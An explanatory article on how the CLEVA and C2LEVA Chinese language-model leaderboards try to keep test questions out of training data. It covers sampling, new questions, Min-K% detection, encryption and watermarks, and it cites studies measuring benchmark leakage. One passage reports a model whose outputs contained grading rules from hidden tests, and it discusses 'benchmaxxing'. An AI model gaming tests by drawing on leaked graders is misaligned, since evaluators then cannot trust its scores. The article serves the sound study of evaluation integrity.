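# How CLEVA guards its tests of Chinese language models against data contamination

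## What data contamination is and what CLEVA set out to do about it

CLEVA (Chinese Language Models Evaluation Platform) is a system for testing large language models on Chinese-language tasks and ranking them on a leaderboard. A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong built it with Shanghai AI Laboratory and published it in August 2023. Such a ranking means little if some of the models were trained on the test questions, and they may well have been. Developers train language models on up to trillions of words of text, much of it copied from the web, where many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are also published.

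Data contamination, also called benchmark leakage, is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can raise the model's score without raising its ability. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of questions it hasn't seen before. If it memorised the answers to 30 questions on a 100-question test during training, it gets those 30 right plus about 42 of the other 70, and scores 72. It then ranks above an uncontaminated model that can answer 65 percent.

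Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, found no unified definition of the term. Some of the studies they review count a reworded or translated test question as contamination, and some distinguish leaks of the question text alone from leaks of the question and answer together. They also cite evidence that a model doesn't always benefit from what it has memorised, which is why the definition above uses "can raise".

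*CLEVA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing. A test instance is one test question with its reference answer. In this task, it is a pair of questions and the correct verdict. A prompt template supplies the wording around the pair ("Are the questions … and … asking the same thing?"). The template and the pair together make a query, which is the text sent to the model. A second template, or a small change such as a synonym swap, makes another query from the same test instance. The pool is all the test material, and a leaderboard round is one dated evaluation in which the platform draws a sample from the pool, tests a set of models on it and ranks them.

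### Accidents and deliberate training on the test

Contamination can be accidental. A web crawler may pick up a test file, or the file may be part of a dataset that someone else compiled. The latter happened to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in 2023. According to the model page for BAAI's *AquilaChat2-34B*, the training data included a mathematics collection of over 2 million samples, recommended by a trusted partner team. The collection contained the entire test set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. Those 1,319 samples made up fewer than one in 1,500 of the total, and routine de-duplication and quality checks missed them because nobody had searched for GSM8K specifically. BAAI withdrew its GSM8K results, then searched all 2 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of its training data for more than twenty other test sets.

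A developer can also train on the test on purpose. This raises the score in the same way as accidental contamination but calls for a different defence. An honest developer who is given a list of test instances will filter them out, but one who wants a higher score can use the same list for training.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition via Assessing Memorization*, deliberately contaminated a model as an experiment. They trained ChatGLM1-6B, a Chinese model older than the exam benchmark M3KE, on between 20 and 100 percent of M3KE's 20,477 questions. Its accuracy generally rose as the share of questions increased, but dipped at 20 percent and again at 80. Even at its best, the contaminated model scored below its successors ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3, which both came out after M3KE. Liu and colleagues took this as a hint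 that the successors had trained on similar material, though it could equally mean that they were better models.

The other tests in the study leave the same doubt. When Liu and colleagues showed each ChatGLM version part of an exam question and asked for the rest, later versions reproduced more of the original text. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, the newer models became much less accurate. Baichuan2-7B, for example, fell from 59.9 to 33.5 percent in social sciences, while ChatGLM1 fell only from 36.5 to 33.1. Both patterns fit memorisation, but GPT-4's rewording may have made some questions harder, and a model that starts near the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options has little accuracy to lose. With the questions removed and only the options left, all the models fell to roughly guessing level, so they had not simply learned which option was correct in each set.

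### The November 2026 measurements

Much more direct evidence came in November 2026 from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Qin and colleagues studied base models, which have only been pre-trained and simply continue the text they are given. Evaluators usually show such a model a few solved questions and one unsolved question, then cut it off after its answer. Qin and colleagues instead let the model keep writing until it reached a length limit. They then compared the extra text with the benchmark's test set, excluding every question that had appeared in the prompt.

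Under their strict matching rule, a test instance counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any accompanying options or passage, and the reference answer. Differences in capitals and spacing didn't matter, but paraphrases didn't count, nor did working programs that differed from the benchmark's solution.

The team tried this on four public base models from Chinese companies, using 20 benchmarks. The table shows the results for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, and the average over all 20 benchmarks. For the adjusted scores, the team recomputed the original scores with every leaked test instance marked wrong.

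| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | HumanEval score, original → adjusted | Average of 20 benchmarks, original → adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 100.00 → 3.66 | 85.17 → 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 98.78 → 25.76 | 80.01 → 75.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 76.37 → 67.84 | 77.95 → 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 88.72 → 82.62 | 79.86 → 78.55 |

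In one run, ERNIE solved a HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four problems and their solutions in test-set order, including the misspelling "examble" from the original file. It also reproduced 85.4 percent of OpenBookQA (elementary science), 80.1 percent of GSM8K and 34.6 percent of GPQA-Main (graduate-level science).

The model was days or weeks old at the time. Baidu's release page of 5 November, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), offers the weights as a common starting point for other developers' training. The same day, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026) reported in *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* that Baidu's own results put the model ahead of others of similar size, and it named the three rivals in the table. After the adjustment, Baidu's model drops from first to last among the four.

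A low adjusted score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't program, though. ERNIE leaked 158 of the 164 HumanEval problems, so it could earn credit on only six. Its adjusted score of 3.66 percent is six out of 164, which means it solved every problem it had not leaked. With so few problems left, HumanEval can no longer show whether ERNIE can program.

The leak counts can be too high or too low. WinoGrande, a benchmark built from pairs of near-identical sentences, showed matches of 12.6 to 14.4 percent for all four models. Qin and colleagues discount these matches because a model that sees one sentence of a pair can write the other without having memorized it. Even a count of zero doesn't prove that the training data were clean. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's questions, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8 percent of the HumanEval+ question texts, yet only 6.1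 percent of the problems met the strict rule.

The figures also don't show whether a leak was deliberate, since test data would leave the same trace whether a crawler collected it by accident or someone added it to cheat. The 20 benchmarks are in English, some with Python code, so the study did not measure leaks of Chinese test sets. It is still relevant to CLEVA's programming task, which is a translation of HumanEval, one of the 20 benchmarks.

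Qin and colleagues distinguish leakage from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer trains on material made to resemble a benchmark but never on the test itself. They suspect benchmaxxing when scores fall on modified versions of familiar tasks. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 83.8 percent of 89 software tasks in their original form and 68.0 percent after small changes. The model also showed signs of leakage. On 9 of 63 tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, an automatic judge found that its output included grading rules that appear in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. The judge found the same problem on one task for its predecessor, Kimi-K3.

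### What CLEVA's authors built, and what they objected to

Li and colleagues designed CLEVA when new Chinese models were appearing almost every week. They started from HELM, a broad 2022 evaluation of English-language models, and added tasks specific to Chinese, such as converting between characters and Pinyin, the romanised spelling. CLEVA has 31 tasks, drawn from 84 datasets with 370,000 test instances. Templates and alterations turn these into over 9 million queries, or about 24 per test instance. In the first evaluation, the team tested 23 models on nine kinds of measure, including accuracy and privacy, and GPT-4 ranked first on accuracy.

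Li and colleagues wanted CLEVA to fix three problems: data contamination, the narrow range of existing Chinese benchmarks, and the lack of standard prompts. They found fault with three of the existing methods for dealing with contamination.

One approach was to look for overlap after the evaluation by searching the training data for long n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that also occur in the test. Li and colleagues name HELM and OpenAI's GPT-4 report as examples. They call such analyses responsible but too late to lower the risk.

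Even a late check lets a developer withdraw a bad number, as BAAI did. The bigger obstacle for an outside leaderboard is access to the training data. Cheng and colleagues class n-gram overlap among the methods that need this data, which a platform that only sends questions to a model does not have. They also show that developers count overlap differently. Google used the share of matching n-grams for PaLM, while Meta tolerated some mismatched tokens for Llama 2, so two laboratories could report different contamination rates for the same leak. A reworded question may also share no long run of text with the original, so an overlap check could miss it.

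C-Eval, a set of 13,948 multiple-choice exam questions in 52 subjects, instead withholds the answers to its test questions. Anyone can download the questions, but the C-Eval dataset card says users must submit their model's responses to get a score. Huang, Bai and colleagues, in *C-EVAL*, give web crawling as the reason for withholding the answers. Li and colleagues reply that the risk of accidental contamination stays high because the test sets of such benchmarks are small and modern training corpora are enormous.

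CLEVA doesn't explain how the contamination would happen, but C-Eval's questions come mostly from mock exams that are free on the internet, and an answer key may well be online too. A determined developer could also work out the answers and train on them. The objection leaves out some of the precautions Huang and colleagues took when they built C-Eval. They avoided the widely copied national exams in favour of mock and local ones, took most questions from PDF and Word files rather than plain web text, and licensed around 2,000 that were not freely available. These steps make it less likely that a crawler has already collected the questions in the same form, but they don't prevent a developer from downloading the finished benchmark and training on it.

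The remaining practice is to keep the questions secret. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*, had crowd-workers write nearly 8,900 prompts meant to provoke unsafe responses, and kept about three quarters of them private. According to Li and colleagues, a developer who wanted a score on the official private test had to hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Sun and colleagues describe the private prompts but don't mention this condition.

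Such a condition makes sense because evaluators who run a model on their own machines never have to show anyone the questions. But Li and colleagues object that the arrangement is unpopular because many developers of leading models treat their weights as highly confidential. A leaderboard that required the weights would lack many of the models that readers most want to compare. Sun and colleagues did rank ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI has not published, but they used the public prompts.

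### Mutual confidentiality

Li and colleagues' alternative is "mutual confidentiality". Developers keep their model's weights and training data to themselves, and the platform reveals as little of its test set as possible. CLEVA asks for API access instead of weights. The developer enters the address of a server that runs the model, and the platform sends its queries there and scores the responses.

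Developers can keep their side of the bargain completely, but the platform cannot, because every query it sends goes to a machine controlled by the developer or a hosting company, and whoever runs that machine can store the query. Anyone who tests a secret question set through an API today has the same problem. Li and colleagues promise only to "minimize the risk" of disclosure. They do this by continually adding new data, which made up about a third of the total at publication, and by drawing a different sample from the pool for each leaderboard round.

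## Filling the pool with new test questions

Li and colleagues report that 33.98 percent of CLEVA's data is newly collected. CLEVA has 370,000 test instances, so about 126,000 are new and about 244,000 come from existing datasets.

Li and colleagues apply the percentage to test instances in one place and to queries in another, so it isn't clear which it measures. The share of test instances that are new equals the share of queries that are new only if new and old instances produce the same number of queries on average. If the percentage refers to queries, and each new test instance produces twice as many as an old one, only about 76,000 test instances, or 20 percent of the pool, would be new.

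### Who made the new questions

Some of the new questions are puzzles that scripts generated by rule, and people wrote or translated the rest. Li and colleagues required crowdworkers to have at least a bachelor's degree in a related subject, and translators to hold professional certificates. They wrote a handbook for each task, answered workers' questions over a messaging platform, and checked the results with software and by eye. They don't report how many questions failed these checks or how many came from each source. They mention translators when describing the new data, so the 33.98 percent probably includes translations of public English questions.

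The checks are for quality. Li and colleagues don't mention searching the web for copies of the new questions, although a worker could easily adapt a reading question from an exam site. One of CLEVA's new tasks, intent understanding, uses a passage followed by four statements about it. The published example, about butterflies in the Amazon, looks much like a school exam question, and they don't say where the passages come from.

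### New, reused and translated tasks

CLEVA's appendix describes the origin of most tasks. The table sorts some of them.

| Origin | Task | Material |
|---|---|---|
| New | Pinyin transliteration | Chinese sentences paired with their Pinyin |
| New | Reasoning primitives | Abstract puzzles from scripts, such as completing a string of brackets |
| Reused | Reading comprehension | C3 (2019), multiple-choice questions about short texts |
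| Reused | Cultural knowledge | ChID (2019), sentences with a missing idiom |
| Reused | Commonsense reasoning | OCNLI (2020), pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other |
| Reused | Mathematical reasoning | Math23K (2017), word problems |
| Translated | Programming | HumanEval (2021), Python problems |
| Translated | Instruction following | English questions from 2023 on which most models do badly |

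When Li and colleagues tested their 23 models in mid-2023, the four reused datasets in the table had been public for three to six years. The language modelling task is at greater risk of contamination because its text comes from CLUECorpus2020, a public collection released for training language models.

The distinction between new and reused questions isn't always clear in the paper either. Li and colleagues list disinformation among the tasks that lacked a Chinese dataset, but they write in the appendix that they sampled its questions from CHEF, a public Chinese fact-checking dataset.

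Scripts offer the best protection against memorised answers because they can generate different puzzles for every round. This only works if the number of possible puzzles is very large. A script for adding two two-digit numbers could produce only 8,100 questions, and a model may have seen them all. A developer who knows the rules can also generate practice puzzles, which would be optimising for the benchmark rather than contamination.

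### How much protection translation gives

Translation is a common way to build tests in languages other than English. In the multilingual benchmarks covered by *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), 56 percent of the dataset–language combinations rely on translated content.

A model may connect a translated question with its original, even though a search for matching text won't. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, deliberately trained models on translated test sets. The models' benchmark scores rose, and existing detection methods missed the contamination.

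Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, did something similar with Arabic translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. All four models improved on the English original. With the full set of translations, Mistral-7B rose from 57.7 to 69.0 percent and Qwen3-1.7B from 55.3 to 58.1. The exposed models also had more training material in total, so part of the rise could come from extra training on multiple-choice questions. Results were mixed on XQuAD, a test in which the model receives a passage containing the answer.

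CLEVA has the opposite situation, with a leaked English original and a Chinese test. Abbas and colleagues cite evidence that models can recall memorised English text when prompted in other languages, but their own experiment doesn't measure how much an English leak would raise a Chinese score.

Translating the programming task into Chinese probably gives almost no protection against contamination. CLEVA's published example is a function that checks whether a list is sorted. The description is in Chinese, but the function name, the eight sample calls and the solution are still Python code. When Qin and colleagues tested Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash, it wrote out HumanEval's problems and solutions from memory. A model that can do this could recognise the problem from the code and give the memorised solution.

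### The missing comparison

Li and colleagues don't report separate scores for new and reused questions, so their results don't show whether the new data made a difference. A model could score lower on new questions because they are harder, even if it isn't contaminated. But harder questions should lower every model's score to some extent, so if most models lose about 5 points on the new questions and one loses 25, contamination becomes a likely explanation for the larger drop.

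This comparison needs old and new questions of the same kind, but in CLEVA they mostly belong to different tasks. A model can be better at idioms than at Pinyin for reasons unrelated to leakage. Leaderboard builders can avoid this problem by writing some new questions for each reused dataset and recording the origin of every test instance.

### Automatic renewal in C2LEVA

Paying people to write questions is slow and expensive, and the questions go out of date. The Hong Kong group's next benchmark, C2LEVA, released in December 2024 and revised in May 2025, uses software for most of this work. In *C2LEVA*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) write that hiding all or part of a test set tends to lose its effect over time, and they cite CLEVA as an example of partial hiding.

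They also argue that new data isn't always unseen. Someone may repost an old test question, and a crawler will then collect it as fresh text. A language model that helps write questions may reproduce something from its training data.

C2LEVA has 22 tasks and 16,115 test instances, 7,126 of them in Chinese. The Chinese part is about 2 percent of the size of CLEVA, but the software can keep rebuilding it. Crawlers collect news, books, film reviews, and rumours from fact-checking sites. In the sentiment task, the star rating of a film review supplies the correct answer. In the typo-fixing task, the software adds errors to a passage from a book, and the model has to restore the original. Scripts generate all 11 reasoning tasks, and GPT-3.5 helps to prepare the disinformation task.

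New test questions may still contain text that a model was trained on. The typo task, for example, draws partly on Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books that are out of copyright. The typos may be new, but the correct passage could have appeared many times in a model's training data. C2LEVA therefore uses a detection method called Min-K% to filter the material that GPT-3.5 helped to write and most of the crawled material.

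### How Min-K% works

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed Min-K% in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* to estimate whether a model has trained on a given text. A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. The method assumes that an unseen text usually contains a few tokens with very low probabilities, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. It averages the logarithms of the lowest k percent of the token probabilities. If the average is above a chosen threshold, the text counts as seen.

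If a text has ten tokens and k is 20, the value that worked best for Shi and colleagues, only the two least likely tokens matter. If their probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01, the average logarithm is about −5.8. If their probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, it is about −2.0. With a threshold of −4, the text would count as seen only in the second case.

Many APIs don't supply these probabilities, and Li and colleagues couldn't know in advance which models they would test. They ran the filter on Llama-3-8B, an open model that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, and assumed that other models had been trained on similar web data. This assumption gets weaker with time, because later models can be trained on questions that appeared online after Meta collected its data.

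The CLEVA team rejected n-gram matching because they couldn't collect and search enough web text. That has since become easier. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool for exact search at internet scale and uses it to check 24 benchmarks. A test entry counts as "dirty" if at least 80 percent of its 50-character stretches occur in the searched text. The tool can't search a model developer's private data, and the 50-character length would need to change for Chinese, where a whole question may be shorter than that.

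### How reliable Min-K% is

Shi and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K%, compared with 0.67 for the best earlier method. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen seen text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The seen texts were Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and the unseen ones were articles about events from 2023 onwards.

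This choice of texts was a serious problem because a method could score well on the test by detecting an article's age rather than whether the model had seen it. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point to a simple word-counting classifier that separated the old articles from the new ones without using the language model. It identified 94.7 percent of the seen texts while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the unseen ones.

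Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from models whose training data and order are public. They picked a point partway through training and compared texts the model had already processed with texts that came later in the same shuffled order. Counting words no longer worked, and neither did Min-K%. The AUC of Min-K% was between 0.489 and 0.502 on five Pythia models and 0.504 on OLMo 7B, all within the margin of error around 0.5.

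The models in this test had at most 7 billion parameters, were trained almost entirely on English data and saw most texts about once. Detection may work better for a benchmark question with hundreds of copies online, since Shi and colleagues found that repeated texts are easier to detect. They also found that detection is harder with shorter texts and larger training sets. Both conditions apply to C2LEVA, which has many short questions and uses a stand-in model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

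Other recent tests give similar results. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores of 0.50 and 0.35 for Min-K% on two models contaminated at a later stage of training. Abbas and colleagues tried a newer variant, Min-K%++, on the models they had trained on Arabic translations. Its AUC on the English MMLU questions was between 0.33 and 0.44, so it did not detect the contamination even though the models' scores had risen.

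If Min-K% can't distinguish seen from unseen questions, the filter may also do some harm, because it would mainly remove text that is easy to predict, whether or not any model has seen it. Li and colleagues don't report their threshold or how many questions the filter removed.

A filter has to judge questions one at a time, which is harder than judging a whole dataset. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a single text's presence in the training data as close to undetectable, while weak signals from across a dataset can add up to something useful. But methods for whole datasets can also fail. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three of them on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 checks gave the right answer.

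One of the three, LLM Dataset Inference, did much better under good conditions and got 28 of 32 checks right. It compares the suspect texts with similar texts that the model has certainly not seen. A leaderboard could create these unseen texts by writing more questions than it needs and never sending the spare ones to any model. The leaderboard would still need token probabilities from the models it wants to check.

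Even then, a negative result can be hard to interpret. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) gives a rough formula for the smallest leak that a check can find 80 percent of the time. If a check covers 1,000 questions and its scores for seen questions are half a standard deviation higher, about 16 percent of the questions would have to be in the training data for the check to find the leak that often. If the difference is only a tenth of a standard deviation, the figure is 79 percent. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small samples, so these numbers are only a guide.

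### Encryption and watermarks

C2LEVA also tries to keep its published questions out of training data. Li and colleagues release the test set in an encrypted archive, under a licence that forbids commercial use and sharing altered versions. A crawler that picks up the archive gets unreadable text, which should prevent many cases of accidental training. Anyone with the password can still train on the questions or repost them.

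Watermarks are meant to deter developers from deliberately training on the test. The software adds random sequences of characters to some test questions. If a model later assigns these sequences higher probabilities than comparable random sequences, it has probably trained on the test. This check also needs token probabilities. Li and colleagues aimed for a p-value of about 0.05, so roughly one clean model in 20 would be wrongly flagged. Across 15 independent checks of clean models, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 54 percent, so a leaderboard would need a stricter threshold.

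The random characters also make the questions harder to answer. Li and colleagues measured this on the fact completion task, in which a model fills a gap in a factual sentence. Scores fell by an average of 11.59 percent of their original value, and by 16.18 percent in Chinese. Claude 3.5 dropped from 43.75 to 26.95 percent in Chinese, falling from first place to a tie for eighth among the 15 models. In practice, Li and colleagues watermark only 5 percent of the questions in this task. At the average loss, that would lower a score by about 0.6 percent of its original value.

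### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2-7B. To check C2LEVA for contamination, they compared its English ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people ask their own questions and vote on answers from anonymous models. The rank correlation was 0.948, where 1 means identical order. They concluded that C2LEVA mitigates contamination.

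The correlation is weak evidence for this, because it depends only on the order of the models. Suppose three models could answer 40, 60 and 80 percent of the questions without having seen them, but each has memorised a third of the test. Their scores rise to 60, 73 and 87 percent, but their order stays the same, so the correlation does too.

Even a leak that helps only one model can be hard to see. If a test ranked 15 models in the same order as Chatbot Arena, except that one placed four spots higher because it had trained on the test, the rank correlation would still be 0.964, higher than C2LEVA's.

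A high correlation makes it less likely that large leaks have reshuffled the whole ranking. To show that C2LEVA's precautions produced the high correlation, Li and colleagues would have to compare C2LEVA with an older public benchmark on the same models. If the older benchmark agreed with Chatbot Arena just as well, we could infer nothing about contamination from the 0.948. They report neither this comparison nor a correlation for the Chinese half of the test.

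## Drawing a fresh sample for each round and running it

Li and colleagues want each CLEVA leaderboard round to use a different sample of the pool, so that the questions from one round are less useful to anyone preparing for the next. How well this works depends on how often old questions reappear.

### From 370,000 test instances to 9 million queries

Li and colleagues report 9 million queries, drawn from 370,000 test instances. They wrote an average of 3.95 prompt templates for each test set, which alone would give about 1.5 million queries. The rest come from altering the text. One kind of alteration adds noise by replacing some words with synonyms or similar-sounding words and swapping a few characters. Four other kinds convert the text to traditional characters, convert it to Cantonese, change Chinese names, or switch gendered terms. With the original text, that makes six versions of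 a test instance. Six versions in 3.95 templates each would give about 8.8 million queries, close to the reported total, though Li and colleagues don't publish a breakdown.

The alterations are meant to measure robustness and fairness, for example whether a model still answers correctly when a question contains typing errors. They do much less against contamination. A new template leaves the question unchanged, and a synonym swap changes only some of the words. Such changes may weaken a model's word-for-word memory of a question, but a developer who has one version can easily produce the others and train on them all. CLEVA's 9 million queries are versions of only 370,000 questions that can leak.

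### The 70 percent rule

Running all 9 million queries on every model would be very expensive, so the platform uses a sample. Li and colleagues estimate the largest error that still gives the sample at least a 70 percent chance of ranking any two models correctly. They then adjust the sampling rate for each test set to stay within that error.

Li and colleagues give no formula, and "any two models" can't be meant literally. If two models are almost equally good, a sample of any reasonable size will rank them correctly only slightly more than half the time. The rule therefore needs a smallest difference that counts, which they don't state. They also don't say whether the correct order is the one the whole pool would give or the one that reflects the models' true ability.

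The following example is only an illustration of what such a rule involves. Suppose model A would answer 60 percent of all possible questions of some kind correctly, model B would answer 58 percent, and their errors are independent. For each question, count +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.02, and the variance is 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.4836, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.695. Over n questions, A's lead follows roughly a normal distribution with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.695/√n. The probability that A comes out ahead is therefore about

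Φ(0.02 × √n / 0.695)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a probability of 70 percent, the value in brackets has to be 0.524, so n is about 330. For 95 percent it has to be 1.645, and n is about 3,270.

Fewer questions are enough if the two models tend to fail on the same ones, because only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect their ranking. With independent errors, this happens on 48 percent of the questions. If both models take the same test and it happens on only 20 percent, the variance falls to about 0.20, and the two sample sizes fall to about 140 and 1,350. This is a good reason to give every model in a round the same questions.

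Several queries made from one test instance, however, give much less information than the same number of separate questions. If the results of any two such queries have a correlation of 0.7, 24 of them give about as much information as 1.4 independent questions. A leaderboard that needs 330 questions therefore can't get them by making 24 variations of each of 14 test instances.

A 70 percent chance is low for a single comparison. The 23 models in CLEVA's first round form 253 pairs, and if every pair only just met the rule, about 76 would be in the wrong order. Most pairs are probably further apart than that. The overall ranking should be more reliable than the ranking on one task, because it combines 31 tasks into a mean win rate. This is the probability that a model beats a randomly chosen other model on a randomly chosen task. If model A is better than model B on all 31 tasks, and each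 task independently has a 70 percent chance of showing it, A will win most of the tasks about 99 percent of the time. Combining tasks doesn't help someone who wants to know which model is better at one task, such as summarisation.

### Running the first round

To test a model, a user chooses the tasks and measures, and CLEVA runs the rest of the evaluation through the model's API. A query normally starts with five solved examples, which stay the same for every question in a test set, and ends with the unsolved question.

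In the first round, Li and colleagues used 6.43 percent of their data. If the percentage refers to test instances, the sample had about 23,800, an average of 283 for each of the 84 datasets. If it refers to queries, the sample had about 579,000.

Even with sampling, testing BLOOMZ-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, took roughly 1,600 GPU hours on Nvidia A100s. That would take a little over eight days on a server with eight of them. If computing time grows in proportion to the sample, the full data would take about 25,000 GPU hours, or more than four months on the same server. For the smaller C2LEVA benchmark, Li and colleagues report about two weeks on eight A100s for the open models and about $2,134 in API fees for the proprietary ones.

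Testing a model through an API also tests whatever the operator has added around it, such as a safety filter. Some of CLEVA's datasets triggered the safety filter of Baidu's ERNIE-Bot, which then returned invalid responses. Li and colleagues blame this for its poor result. A leaderboard should therefore count refused and invalid responses separately from wrong answers.

### What a "unique" sample guarantees

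Li and colleagues write that every round has a "unique" test set, but they don't define the word. If it means only that a set differs from every other by at least one question, it guarantees almost nothing, because random samples of this size would practically never be identical anyway. A unique set can still contain many questions from earlier rounds, which give developers an advantage.

The strictest approach would be never to reuse a test instance. At 6.43 percent per round, the pool would last 15 rounds.

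If the platform instead draws test instances at random from the whole pool for each round, each instance has a 93.57 percent chance of being left out of a round. Its chance of being left out of ten rounds in a row is 0.9357 to the tenth power, or about 51 percent, so about 49 percent of the pool would have been drawn at least once by then.

Drawing individual queries at random would be far worse, because a single round would use about 80 percent of all test instances in at least one form. Each instance has about 24 queries, and the chance that a round includes none of them is 0.9357 to the power of 24, or about 20 percent. Even if the second sample consisted entirely of new queries, most of them could come from test instances already used in the first.

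The table shows how many of the test instances in the next round would have appeared in an earlier one.

| Rounds already held | No test instance used twice | Test instances drawn at random | Queries drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6% | 80% |
| 5 | 0% | 28% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 49% | almost 100% |
| 15 | too few left for a round | 63% | almost 100% |

Li and colleagues don't specify which method they use. They describe sampling from "9 million augmented instances", which sounds like drawing queries. But their robustness measure takes a model's worst result across the altered versions of each test instance, so the platform has to send several versions of the same instance. Drawing a test instance and then using all its queries would be a natural way to do this, and would put CLEVA in one of the first two columns.

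The difference could be large. Suppose the platform has drawn test instances at random for ten rounds, and a developer has stored all the questions, worked out the answers and trained a model on them. If the model could answer 60 percent of unseen questions and had memorized every answer it trained on, it would score about 79 percent in the next round. This is an upper limit, because real models don't memorize everything they train on.

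Even 15 rounds without reuse is optimistic, because small test sets run out sooner. HumanEval, the source of CLEVA's programming task, has only 164 problems. In the example with models at 60 and 58 percent, using all 164 would give only a 64 percent chance of ranking the models correctly. Applying the 70 percent rule to such a small difference would therefore use the whole test set in every round, leaving no fresh problems for the next one.

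Higher accuracy also uses up the pool faster, so anyone building a leaderboard has to decide how many wrong rankings to accept in return for more rounds. If a 6.43 percent sample just meets the 70 percent rule, then by the same normal approximation, raising the chance to 80 percent would take about 17 percent of the pool per round, allowing six rounds without reuse. A 90 percent chance would take 38 percent, allowing two rounds, and a 95 percent chance would take 63 percent, allowing only one.

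New questions can make the pool last longer, but the platform would need about 23,800 new test instances per round to replace those it uses. Sampling also doesn't protect the roughly two thirds of the pool that come from existing datasets if a model has already trained on them, because a model that has memorised a full dataset has also memorised any sample from it.

### How questions leave the platform

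Li and colleagues list seven of the 23 models in the first round as having limited access. These came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Baidu, and a partnership of Shanghai AI Laboratory and SenseTime. Their operators could keep every question in the sample, but the platform could run the 16 open models on its own machines, where no outsider would see the questions.

An operator doesn't receive the reference answers but can often work them out. People can answer many of the questions easily, and a stronger model can answer others. Free software is enough for Pinyin. Li and colleagues use one such program, pypinyin, to produce the correct answers in C2LEVA.

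Shanghai AI Laboratory helped build CLEVA and also co-developed InternLM-104B, one of the models ranked on it. Li and colleagues don't describe any separation between the people who held the test questions and those who trained the model. Nothing suggests that the test questions were shared, but when a model developer helps run a leaderboard, the organizers should explain how they prevent this.

A round also needs a closing date, because the longer a sample is in use, the more time developers have to obtain the questions. Li and colleagues finished testing OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 17 June 2023 and Anthropic's Claude-instant on 21 July. If they used one sample throughout, it had been in use for more than a month by the end. A developer who joins an existing round months later has even more time to obtain the questions.

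Test questions can also leak through the service that lets users test their own models. If every request gets a new random sample of test instances, a developer can collect about half the pool with ten requests. If every request gets the same sample, the developer can train on the questions from the first attempt and try again. Li and colleagues don't mention a limit on requests. A leaderboard could allow each developer one scored attempt per round and record which questions each organisation has received.

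CLEVA material also became available through HELM, the open-source evaluation software from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). According to Stanford CRFM's *Releases* page, version 0.3.0 added 31 CLEVA scenarios (HELM's term for test setups). People run HELM themselves, so they need the questions and reference answers to score a model on a CLEVA scenario.

Stanford CRFM's documentation page, *Scenarios*, prints sample questions from most CLEVA tasks, usually with the answers. Some come from tasks that CLEVA introduced, such as an intent understanding question about a passage on a reptile fossil, for which the page lists B as the correct answer. The page warns that users can't run another benchmark's scenario because it needs private data. The CLEVA entries have no such warning, which suggests that at least some of the CLEVA data was available to anyone.

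The documentation doesn't specify how much of the pool was released. Users select CLEVA data by version, subtask and template number, so the release could have been a small sample, the questions from the first round or something larger. The size matters because the released questions would come with answers and reach far more people than the API operators.

Publishing test questions also lets other researchers check the scores and find mistakes in the questions. A leaderboard's organizers can get these benefits with little downside if they publish a sample after its round closes and never use those questions again. If they keep drawing from the whole pool, published questions will return in later rounds.

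### Comparing scores from different rounds

Changing the questions between rounds makes it harder to tell whether models are improving. Suppose a model would answer 60 percent of all possible questions correctly and takes a test of 330 questions in each of two rounds. The standard error is 2.7 percentage points for each score and 3.8 for the difference between them. Even if the model stayed the same, its score could easily change by 5 points, and about one time in 20 it would change by more than 7.5. This is less of a problem when comparing models within a round, because they all answer the same questions.

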